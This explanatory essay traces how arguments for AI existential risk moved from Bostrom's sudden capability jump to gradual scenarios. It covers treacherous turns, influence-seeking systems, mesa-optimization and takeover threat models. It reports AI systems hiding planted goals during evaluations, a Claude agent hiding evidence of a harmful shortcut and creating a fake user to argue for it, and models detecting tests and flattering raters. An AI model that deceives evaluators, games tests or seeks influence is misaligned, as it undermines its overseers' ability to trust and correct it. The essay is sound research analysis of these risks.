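# Tom Adamczewski on how the arguments for AI risk shifted

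## The early case for AI risk and its reliance on a sudden jump in capability

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski argues that the reasons people give for treating advanced AI as a threat to humanity's long-term future have changed. The early case depended on a sudden jump in an AI system's capabilities. Most of the arguments that became prominent later don't need such a jump, but their proponents have worked them out in less detail.

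Adamczewski wrote the essay in February 2019 at the Governance of AI Programme, part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and published it on 25 May on his blog, Fragile Credences. In an opening note, he admits that the essay has "significant flaws" and says he did not expect to have time to fix them because he was starting a new job. He credits many of the ideas to Ben Garfinkel, who was "especially generous with his time". Adamczewski later joined Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI.

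In the essay, the alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in the capability of one AI system. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

### Bostrom's argument

The main statement of the early case is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Adamczewski was working. Adamczewski reads the book as arguing that the alignment problem is the source of the risk, that AI capability will jump sharply, and that the two together make an existential catastrophe likely. An AI with the wrong goals is more dangerous the more powerful it is, and a jump would make it very powerful before anyone had practice correcting systems like it.

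*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), published a few months before Adamczewski's essay, attributes the field's founding thesis to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and notes that Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano reject the idea of very fast, discontinuous growth. The following year, Garfinkel examined Bostrom's argument in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

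"Assumption", Adamczewski's word for the role of the jump, is slightly unfair to Bostrom, who spends a chapter arguing for something close to it. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and the AI starts helping to improve itself. He thinks recalcitrance may well fall at the same time. He classifies the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long it takes: minutes to days, months or years, or decades or centuries. He thinks one of the two shorter periods is likely but does not rule out the longest. These categories describe duration, but much of the essay's reading depends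 on the separate question of whether a short transition must also be sudden.

In the extended summary of *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski lists three conclusions that he thinks a sudden jump in capability makes possible: one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and a treacherous turn would be likely.

### One system pulls ahead

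A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals large enough to let one actor take control of the world. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, sets out his argument that gaining this advantage depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size matters little if the transition to superintelligence takes decades, but if it takes a week, the leader may finish before the runner-up has started. The spread of ideas and government intervention also affect the gap.

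In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano considered what would happen if progress were gradual instead. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group earns more by selling its invention than by hoarding it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a rise conceivable but unlikely, and added in the comments that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

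This threshold is probably too high, since an actor could perhaps seize control with much less than half of the world's output. One reader of Grace's guide brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease and local allies contributed much to those victories, and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. Still, Christiano's main point holds. Without an unusually large and quick gain, it is hard to say why AI would put one group in charge of the world when earlier technologies did not.

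One way to avoid this difficulty is to compare AI with humans instead of comparing rival projects with one another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to build, does this in *The Problem*, its 2025 statement of the case for extinction risk. *The Problem* predicts that superintelligent AI will very quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage "over humans". Ten equally advanced systems would outmatch humanity as thoroughly as one, and if all ten had the wrong goals, the lack of a single winner would do little to protect people. An AI might also destroy civilization and itself in the same attack, which would be an existential catastrophe without world domination. A sudden jump in capability therefore matters much less to the claim that humans lose than to the story in which one system takes over.

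### Learning from accidents

Engineers make most technologies safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing them. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski argues that gradual progress would allow the same approach with AI, because AI would stay at each level of capability long enough for people to deploy systems, see small accidents and correct the misalignment. He allows that a moderate jump could lead to accidents that kill thousands of people, but he thinks only a very strong discontinuity could produce a single moment in which AI causes an existential catastrophe.

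The reader who quoted the passage agreed that slower is easier but disagreed about how slow is slow enough. This reader thought 200 years would be slow enough and found anything faster increasingly doubtful. The reader imagined years or decades of worsening accidents while nobody solves the alignment problem, or while safe designs turn out much weaker than unsafe ones and people can't resist the unsafe ones. In this scenario, each accident starts a bitter dispute. Some countries ban the research, and others speed it up because they think smarter systems will help with alignment. The accidents grow until there is one that humanity can't recover from.

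The scenario involves no jump in capability. It requires instead that the problem stays unsolved despite a long series of lessons, and that governments fail to stop the work in the meantime. Neither is far-fetched, but the argument now rests on claims about politics and the difficulty of a technical problem, and the reader offered it only as "just a thought". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops a related possibility more carefully, in which smaller disruptions from AI wear down markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

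MIRI disputes the assumption that experience with weaker AI systems carries over to stronger ones. It argues that many alignment problems do not appear in systems too weak to do serious harm, so developers must solve them "on the first critical try". Tests on an AI that has no real option to take over do not show what it would do once it had one, just as giving a candidate for high office power in a board game would not show whether they would abuse real power.

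This is a different kind of break from the one Adamczewski describes. An AI's capability could rise by small steps and at some point pass the level at which taking over becomes possible, and everything learned before then would come from a situation in which it wasn't. This is a strong argument against expecting good behaviour in tests to prove safety, but a weaker one against hoping to learn something useful on the way. Gradual progress would produce systems just short of that level, which might be able to take over a company's network but not a country, and their behaviour in small bids for control would be evidence about larger ones. MIRI's conclusion that failure to halt development leads to extinction with a probability above 90 percent holds only if that evidence is nearly worthless or comes too late to use.

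### The treacherous turn

In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough to win. Adamczewski ties this to a sudden jump in capability because, without one, people would presumably see less capable systems try and fail to hide their goals before any system succeeded. The clearest statement of this reason is in a newsletter summary that a reader posted under *A shift in arguments for AI risk*.

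Bostrom's text only partly fits this reading. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, begins with AI growing "gradually more capable" over years and decades. Driverless trucks crash, a military drone kills civilians, and engineers respond by building smarter systems that have fewer accidents. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and its behaviour improves as they gradually raise its intelligence. When they let it out, it strikes. People learn by trial and error throughout this story, but they draw the wrong lesson. The AI's behaviour changes suddenly, even though its capability may have risen quite smoothly.

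Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI at first has nothing to hide. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it can only do this by giving good answers and earning good profits. Then it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Earlier systems would not have shown failed attempts at deception, because they had no reason to deceive. Even so, gradual progress would probably give hints. MIRI observes that training AI on human ratings already produces flattery, which is a mild case of pleasing the sponsor in the wrong way.

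Later evidence on the main version matches what Adamczewski's argument predicts, in that clumsy deceivers appeared before skilled ones. MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which a model trained with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and reasoned incompetently about when to lie. Apollo Research reported similar findings for OpenAI's o1-preview later that year. Because the researchers planted the instructions themselves, the Anthropic result is evidence that a model can conceal a goal, but it is little evidence of how often training would give a model a goal worth concealing.

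This does little to reassure MIRI. It thinks observers who see poor attempts conclude too soon that the behaviour is harmless, and that developers who train against visible signs of bad intent may end up hiding those signs. If so, a treacherous turn remains possible under gradual progress, though it would not come as a complete surprise. The remaining danger depends on whether people act on the warnings.

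### Sudden progress and fast progress

Much of the disagreement so far comes from treating "sudden" and "fast" as the same thing. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* follows Christiano in separating them. Progress is discontinuous if capability, or its rate of growth, jumps, and fast if growth follows a single unbroken pattern that is very steep.

Suppose a leading developer's AI starts with a capability of 1, measured by how much research it can do in a month, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The table compares them after ten months. In the last row, the leader has just made its jump in capability and the rival has not yet done so.

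| Path of progress | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage | Time for the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth, doubling every year | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 times | 12 months |
| Fast and smooth, doubling every month | 1,024 | 128 | 8 times | 1 month |
| Smooth but accelerating (hyperbolic) | 1,024 | 3.3 | about 310 times | about 7 hours |
| Slow, then a jump in month ten | 1,024 | 1.5 | about 680 times | none |

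Steady fast growth gives the leader a moderate advantage and leaves a month at each level to find faults, while the jump gives an enormous advantage and leaves no time. The third row does not fit Adamczewski's division well, because its path has no jump, yet its outcome is much nearer to the fourth row's than to the second's. In Grace's account of his chapter, Bostrom likewise argues that if growth accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. His argument needs a transition that is short compared with both the lead between projects and the time people take to respond. A discontinuity guarantees such a transition, and sharp enough acceleration would also produce one.

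Speed is also easier to defend than discontinuity. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a critic of MIRI's 2025 book who accepts that AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years, but sees no good argument for highly discontinuous progress. A transition of only months would prevent a good deal of trial and error. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that institutions would have no time for long deliberation at such a pace, even if the AI is aligned.

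### The trend in measured capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing to a running record of AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. Most benchmarks separate good models from better ones only for a short time, so the index combines about 40 of them. It gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and an S-shaped curve relates the difference between the two to the model's score on that benchmark.

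Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.6. Adding 14 points a year to that score gives about 161 in mid-June 2026, which matches what Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored that month, according to ProPakistani (2026).

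That is a steady climb with no jump. No developer was far ahead, either. Claude Fable 5 led the next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by a single point, which is less than four weeks of progress at the trend rate. That lead is also much smaller than the uncertainty around a single score. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for o1-mini, for example, runs from 133 to 138. Gaps that small are mildly reassuring for anyone worried about a decisive strategic advantage, though the index can rank only models with benchmark scores, and a developer's unreleased systems may have none.

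The trend cannot show whether a discontinuity is coming, partly because its units have no fixed size. *General capability* compares this with temperature, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI capability has that property, so a small increase in score can reflect a large gain in ability, and a straight line on the index could be an explosion or a slowdown on a better scale. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, which would be useful warning if the transition took years but too late if it took days. Bostrom's argument also concerns what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and progress could be smooth up to that point whether or not it jumps afterward. No score on the index corresponds to the threshold in MIRI's argument, which is the point at which a system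 could take over.

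## The arguments that do not need a sudden jump

If AI progress stays smooth and no developer gets far ahead, people could still lose control of the future, but more slowly and to many AI systems instead of one. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* attributes this argument to Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. They argue that unless people solve the alignment problem before advanced AI spreads through the economy, human values will gradually stop shaping the future. Adamczewski thinks neither has decided whether this loss of influence would count as an existential catastrophe.

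### Getting what people can measure

Christiano published the fullest version of the argument in March 2019, a month after Adamczewski finished his text. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the premise that trial and error works well only for goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but a friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants has no quick way to measure success.

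Machine learning makes the campaigner's kind of task much easier and helps less with the friend's. Christiano therefore expects society to pursue stand-ins for what it wants with increasing skill. Companies pursue profit as a stand-in for value to customers, and police forces try to reduce complaints as a stand-in for safety. These stand-ins work for a while, but eventually the easiest way to reduce complaints is to suppress them, and the easiest way to make a profit is to manipulate customers and regulators.

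People will notice some of this and improve the measures. In *What failure looks like*, improving the measures also becomes so complicated that people hand it to AI systems, which also learn from measurable results. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Meanwhile, many people are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a moment when everyone recognises that humans have lost control.

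This is easy to believe because it resembles lobbying and bad management, but that resemblance also makes it hard to say how bad it would be. Societies have long lived with misleading measures without losing the ability to correct them, so the argument depends on human reasoning falling permanently behind. Wiblin and Harris report that Ben Garfinkel similarly found some of the newer arguments plausible but fragile, and hard to evaluate because nobody had set them out at length.

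### Ten evenly matched systems

MIRI points out that ten equally advanced AI systems could defeat humanity as thoroughly as one could, and the same is true if humanity loses influence slowly. Suppose ten companies each run an equally capable AI system, and none of the systems' goals match human goals. Together the systems start out controlling 1 percent of the world's resources. Their resources grow by 30 percent a year, while human-controlled resources grow by 3 percent.

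| Year | Share people control | Share all ten AI systems control | Share each AI system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 51.5% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 8.4% | 91.6% | 9.2% |
| 40 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 9.9% |

No system gains on another or controls more than a tenth of the world, so none has a decisive strategic advantage. The human share still falls to almost nothing, because it depends only on the difference between 30 percent and 3 percent. If one system held half of the AI total instead of a tenth, the human share would be the same in every row.

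Grace's statement of the basic case, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, requires only that a group of superhuman systems with bad goals can together take control of the future.

If one of the ten evenly matched systems were aligned with what people want, people would keep about a tenth of the world through it. If a single system won, they would get everything or nothing. The gradual version can therefore end in partial failure, which may be one reason to hesitate before calling it an existential risk.

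The example also assumes that people never take their resources back. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano explained why they might be unable to. If people delegate the world's work to 100 billion AI workers, they create a collective far more powerful than themselves. Almost everyone doing anything, counting the AI workers, would oppose reversing the change. But in the table, people control most of the world's resources for more than 19 years, which gives them a long time to act.

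### Where the wrong goals might come from

So far we have assumed that the ten systems have the wrong goals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the counterargument that AI may not tend to have bad goals. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes one way AI could develop such goals.

Training searches through a huge number of possible ways for a model to behave and keeps those that score well. A model that seeks influence would also score well, because doing what the developers reward is a good way to gain it. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such a model. Many different goals would make influence useful, which is a reason to worry, but training changes a model in small steps, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the model is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. He finds it very plausible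 that influence-seeking would appear without a special effort to prevent it.

Developers would struggle to remove influence-seeking behavior. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain it. Christiano expects such systems to be useful and well behaved until society can no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. At that point they would no longer have a reason to cooperate. This resembles a treacherous turn but needs no jump in capability, because the systems' incentives change as society comes to depend on them.

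Mesa-optimization is a closely related idea, in which training produces a model that itself pursues a goal, and that goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Suppose they train a model to find the exit in mazes where every exit is green. The model might instead learn to plan routes to green objects. Its developers couldn't tell the difference from its score until it met a maze with a grey exit and a green plant, where it would skilfully find its way to the plant. A model that understood its situation might perform well on purpose, so that its developers wouldn't change its real goal.

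Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which appeared in June 2019, after Adamczewski published his essay. The essay's extended summary does not mention the idea, so it belongs with the later development of the argument. As *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out, most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats an AI as having certain goals from the moment someone turns it on. In mesa-optimization, by contrast, the goal emerges during training, and the developers may not know what it is.

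In his post, Christiano calls influence-seeking an instance of "optimization daemons", an older name for much the same thing as mesa-optimization. But a mesa-optimizer is a single trained model, and its goal might be harmless, such as finding green objects. An influence-seeking pattern can exist in one model or across an economy of interacting systems, much as a bureaucracy can try to expand without any one official planning it. The two ideas overlap dangerously when a trained model has an accidental goal that more influence would help it reach.

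### Fixing the faults early

If misaligned systems start out weak, people should be able to repair them before they become dangerous. Adamczewski leaves open why this would not happen. In Noema, sceptics of extinction risk similarly argue that researchers can step in at several natural checkpoints.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in his newsletter summary of *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He thinks misalignment probably won't be easy to fix, even if people can see it early. They may also keep using the system because, at a low level of capability, it is "aligned enough" to be useful.

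Shah's argument depends on both claims, because people could fix an easy fault or switch off a useless system. It also depends on the fault becoming more harmful as systems improve. Shah expects humanity to cope, but mostly because he has a general faith in people's ability to handle problems. He says nobody has a good specific account of how they would handle this one.

Experience with weak systems might not help much either. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, quotes Christiano's 2016 argument that building advanced AI with known methods would not necessarily teach people anything that made alignment more approachable. A contributor to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* is more hopeful. They argue that people don't have to align a superintelligence on their own, because they can first align a somewhat weaker system, then work with it to align the next one, and so on. This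 is an advantage of gradual progress, but it requires each system to be trustworthy enough to help align its successor.

Events in 2026 offer a partial test. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic's models have had similar problems. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts a case that Christiano described in a lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent took a harmful shortcut, hid the evidence from the person in its way, and created a fake user to argue on its behalf.

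People saw these faults while the systems were still too weak to take over, as the argument for early repair predicts, but they have not yet found the reliable fix that Shah expected. Christiano blames training that rewards a high score instead of real help, the problem with measurable goals that he described in 2019. He helped invent one of the main methods of this kind, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

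OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra gives more support to those who expect misalignment to be fixed early. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the company had dropped the model's planned release because it fell short in alignment tests. Shah's reply suggests that developers should find it difficult to give up a useful product because of misalignment, but OpenAI did so, at least for a time. However, a model is easiest to give up before any customer depends on it. The evidence against Shah would be stronger if a developer withdrew a widely used and profitable system for the same reason.

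Alignment tests also catch only the faults a model shows. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, since a model might pass either because it is aligned or because it recognised the test.

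Today's models may be the easy ones to align. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than people feared, but that the hardest problem remains untouched because models are not yet really superhuman. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably even choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a typical human would want, but he is still very worried about future systems.

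### Risks that remain if alignment succeeds

Adamczewski also discusses three risks unrelated to the alignment problem. People could misuse AI, for example to attack others or to make a totalitarian government very hard to overthrow. AI could make war between great powers more likely. It could also lead to value erosion, in which competition forces people or institutions to give up things they value.

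None of these arguments depends on a sudden jump in capability, and Adamczewski thinks the risks they describe are rarely existential in scale. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* also raises the objection that the arguments might apply to any important technology. Railways, for example, changed the balance of power between states, and factories forced people to give up ways of life they valued.

This objection is fairly strong when applied to war. One reader of the essay noted that worries about arms races depend on people expecting sudden growth in capability, which would reward whoever achieved it first. That expectation could lead to war even if it were wrong, because a government that expected its rival to leap ahead might attack first.

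The objection is weaker against arguments about misuse. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI could replace them, and no earlier technology could do that on a large scale.

Value erosion has a similar answer. Competition has so far had a limit, because companies and governments have had to keep the people they need healthy, educated and reasonably willing to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops this point, arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces people, that dependence weakens. Losing influence over one of these systems also makes it harder to keep influence over the others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies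 can use their wealth to shape the laws.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require any AI system to seek power, and they regard a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe. Their paper fills in much of the detail Adamczewski found missing, and it blurs his distinction between misalignment and value erosion. It is less convincing about why people would fail to use the votes and property they start with. Oil states suggest that people could either lose their influence or keep it. Some governments with large oil revenues pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway is still a democracy.

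Competition can also create risk even if someone solves the alignment problem. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that the advantage of moving first creates intense pressure to release advanced AI quickly, so a developer might not take the time to use the solution.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a different answer to the objection about other technologies, arguing that AI would bring many of them with it. Forethought expects that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, about a century's worth of technological progress will happen in a decade, even if computing power stops growing and AI does not improve itself in a feedback loop. New weapons and AI-enabled dictatorships could then arrive close together. People would have to make some of the resulting decisions before an aligned superintelligence existed to handle them. The paper adds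 little to the case that AI will be misaligned, but progress this fast would leave much less time for the early repair that gradual progress seemed to offer.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano now expects the danger much sooner than his story of slow decline might suggest. He opened his lectures in Toronto that November by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He considers it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

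Wells quotes him describing a takeover in which AI "systems" pursue goals and "call the shots", and trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military. He has not adopted Bostrom's picture of a single winner, but the important gap is still between AI and humans.

The main change is speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as worrying most, in the short term, that AI is automating AI research and could rapidly increase the quality and amount of work going into it. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. *What failure looks like* already said that if progress were fast enough, the same basic problems would occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world.

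That removes much of the protection people hoped to get from gradual progress, even if capability never jumps. Christiano's forecast could be wrong, and his figures are judgments, not the output of a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that hundreds of recent mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems helped change Christiano's mind. Those results are strong evidence of the systems' capability but much weaker evidence about their goals.

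Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave these views as a private citizen. According to Constantin, he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months, possibly six to twelve. His reason adds another difficulty for early repair, because by the time a developer discovers a serious fault and wants to slow down, someone could have stolen its methods and raced ahead.

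## Which argument people act on, and how readers answered the essay

A researcher can find several of these arguments plausible but act on only one. Adamczewski thought it was often unclear which argument people were acting on, and in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* he asked people who work on AI to specify it.

Which argument people act on affects how strong the case for working on AI is. If most people in the field are there because they expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities, evidence of smooth progress should lead some of them to work on something else. It also affects what they should do. Someone worried about a jump needs a solution to the alignment problem before the first very capable system exists, while someone worried about war might do more good by working on treaties. It affects conversations with sceptics too, who may work hard to refute the sudden jump when the other person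 never relied on it.

### Three attitudes and a fourth

Adamczewski describes three attitudes among longtermists, people who care most about the long-term future. Some work on AI because they think a jump is probable, and would turn to another cause if they stopped thinking so, which makes the likelihood of a jump a crux for them. Others have reasons to work on AI that don't depend on a jump. Still others work on AI because a jump is possible. How likely it is matters little to them, since they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future. He calls these attitudes stylised and expects many people to hold a mixture.

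One reader thought a common attitude was missing from the essay. This reader's impression was that many people persuaded by the jump arguments think a jump is less than 50 percent likely, perhaps very unlikely, but likely enough to prepare for. They would still switch to another cause if the probability fell far enough.

Some invented numbers show how the attitudes differ. Suppose a jump would bring a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe, while a rival cause, such as preventing engineered pandemics, carries a 1 percent risk that is equally easy to reduce. If AI is dangerous only when there is a jump, then:

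risk from AI = chance of a jump × 20 percent

AI then comes first whenever a jump is more than 5 percent likely. The last column of the table adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if progress is gradual.

| Chance of a jump | Risk from AI if only a jump is dangerous | Risk from AI if gradual progress is also dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1% | about 2% |
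| 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Someone who thinks a jump is only 6 percent likely should still choose AI, even though they expect no jump. The reader found this attitude missing. At 1 percent, they should choose the rival cause unless gradual progress is dangerous too. In the last column, AI is the better choice however unlikely a jump is, so the likelihood of a jump is no longer a crux.

If nobody could do anything about the rival cause, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a jump would make AI the top priority. That position is hard to defend, because work on pandemics, nuclear war and everything else would have to be nearly useless for the long-term future.

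The example also assumes that effort achieves as much in a gradual future as in a sudden one. A participant in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion of a later report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, doubted this. If one AI quickly takes control, changing its goals beforehand would have enormous influence. If many generations of AI systems slowly take over the economy, it is harder to change the outcome in a predictable way. If work on the gradual risk achieves half as much, the likelihood of a jump becomes a crux again, because AI then comes first only if a jump is more than about 2.6 percent likely. However, a jump would also leave less time to do the work, which would reduce how much effort achieves in a sudden future.

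### The essay's reception

Ngo posted the essay's extended summary on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, with Adamczewski's permission. It drew only a few comments.

Shah gave the most direct answer to Adamczewski's question. He is moved most by the argument that AI will have a very large impact, so it is worth some effort to make that impact positive. This argument holds under almost any forecast about jumps in AI progress, but it gives little guidance about what to work on. It also assumes that people have a feasible way to influence AI's long-term effects, a premise that *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* credits to Garfinkel. People during the industrial revolution may have had no feasible way to influence its long-term effects. Ngo guesses that AI will be easier to influence because it will develop faster and concentrate power in fewer hands.

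Another reader felt discouraged from commenting because they suspected that people had already discussed the essay at length in a private document. Any new comment might then repeat something Adamczewski had heard and left out. Some of his open questions seemed to this reader to have fairly obvious answers, but he did not appear to be around to say whether he had considered them.

The complaint is fair, since Adamczewski was asking other people to explain themselves in public. Garfinkel later described the same problem across the field, where people who noticed a gap in an argument kept quiet because they assumed someone had filled it in a private document.

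### Six arguments for one conclusion

Ngo had raised a similar concern in January 2019, after a conference where people gave him very different reasons for caring about AI safety. He identified six arguments and thought a person could believe any one of them without believing the others:

- A superintelligent AI that maximises anything other than human values will seize control.
- Even if developers knew exactly what they wanted, they would not know how to make an AI try to do it.
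- Competition will put AI systems in charge of the economy, and their decisions will become too complex for people to correct.
- No person or institution can be trusted with absolute power over very long periods.
- People may misuse AI or make catastrophic mistakes with it.
- AI will have such large effects that it is worth studying how to direct them.

Ngo considered this variety weak evidence against the quality of the arguments. When a field changes its reasons but keeps its conclusion, its members may be rationalizing what they already believe. He also gave a counterargument, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared deliberate use, accidents, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability. A movement against nuclear weapons might have looked just as divided, but its concern would still have been reasonable.

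*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* leaves open whether outsiders should treat the variety of arguments as evidence for or against the risk. It reports general agreement on a simpler argument, which is that nothing forces superhuman agents to treat humans well, just as nothing forces humans to treat gorillas well. People should therefore want a good technical reason to expect good treatment, and they don't yet have one.

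Ngo later moved in the same direction in a note on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, merging the first three arguments and a strong form of the last into one "second species" argument. He also stopped treating the untrustworthiness of people with absolute power as an AI safety problem. These changes leave much less variety among the arguments to explain, but the merged argument is too broad to determine which research to do.

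### New people or changed minds

One reader of Adamczewski's essay suggested that the community's membership had changed more than its arguments. In this reader's view, some people in 2010 surely already thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but they were not yet part of the community.

Ngo considered this explanation alongside two others. The early proponents might have changed their minds, or they might have held these views all along and emphasised different ones. An early participant in the field favoured the last explanation, recalling that people had worried from the beginning about competition between AI systems and about flawed human values. Ngo doubted that any one explanation accounted for most of the shift.

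Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) provide some evidence in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Of those, 69 percent had lowered their estimate for the scenario in *Superintelligence* since their first year in the field, so new people joining the field can't fully explain the shift. Some respondents may still accept Bostrom's premises but now expect a different catastrophe first.

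Ngo thought that people changing their minds would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A commenter replied that people in any important field sometimes change their minds. The commenter has a point. Such changes count against a field only if they are more common in mistaken fields than in sound ones, and nobody in the exchange had figures on how common they are in either.

### Garfinkel's objections to the classic arguments

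Garfinkel is one of the people who changed their minds. He entered the field after reading *Superintelligence*, which he found quite convincing. In his interview with Howie Lempel, which Wiblin and Harris published, he objects to the "brain in a box" assumption that AI will change the world little until one system, within perhaps a day or a month, becomes roughly as capable as a human mind. He treats the later jump to superintelligence as a separate question, which he thinks others have discussed extensively. He suggests that AI might take over tasks gradually, so that the first system able to do everything a person can do would arrive when other systems already outperformed people at most things.

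He also questions whether developers could make a system highly capable while failing to give it suitable goals. Machine learning already produces behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify, such as recognising a face, so a system might learn human preferences in a similar way.

He also objects to the claim that AI will probably have a dangerous goal because most possible goals are dangerous. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include an open one, but engineers don't choose a combination at random. This is a good objection to arguing from a count of possible goals, but it doesn't show that training favours safe goals. Christiano's worry about influence-seeking is that training might not favour them.

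Garfinkel compares the classic case to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem might still be true, but the proof hasn't established it. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident fell roughly tenfold. In the earlier example, a tenfold fall would cut the AI risk from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, and the rival cause would then come first.

A smaller change might make no difference. One listener put the chance of a transition lasting less than six months at about 50 percent after reading *Superintelligence*, then lowered it to 5 to 20 percent after hearing Garfinkel. If that were the chance of a jump, AI would still come first at almost every value in that range.

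Garfinkel also wouldn't want millions of dollars and many careers to depend on the newer arguments, many of which came down to "a couple of blog posts". He mentions the economist Robin Hanson's response to Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Hanson thought it described a familiar problem, in which someone hires an agent whose interests differ from their own, and saw nothing in economics to suggest that a smarter agent makes the problem worse. A smarter doctor, for example, isn't necessarily more dangerous. Christiano replied, and then the debate fizzled out. Garfinkel wanted someone to study the economics properly and write a longer answer.

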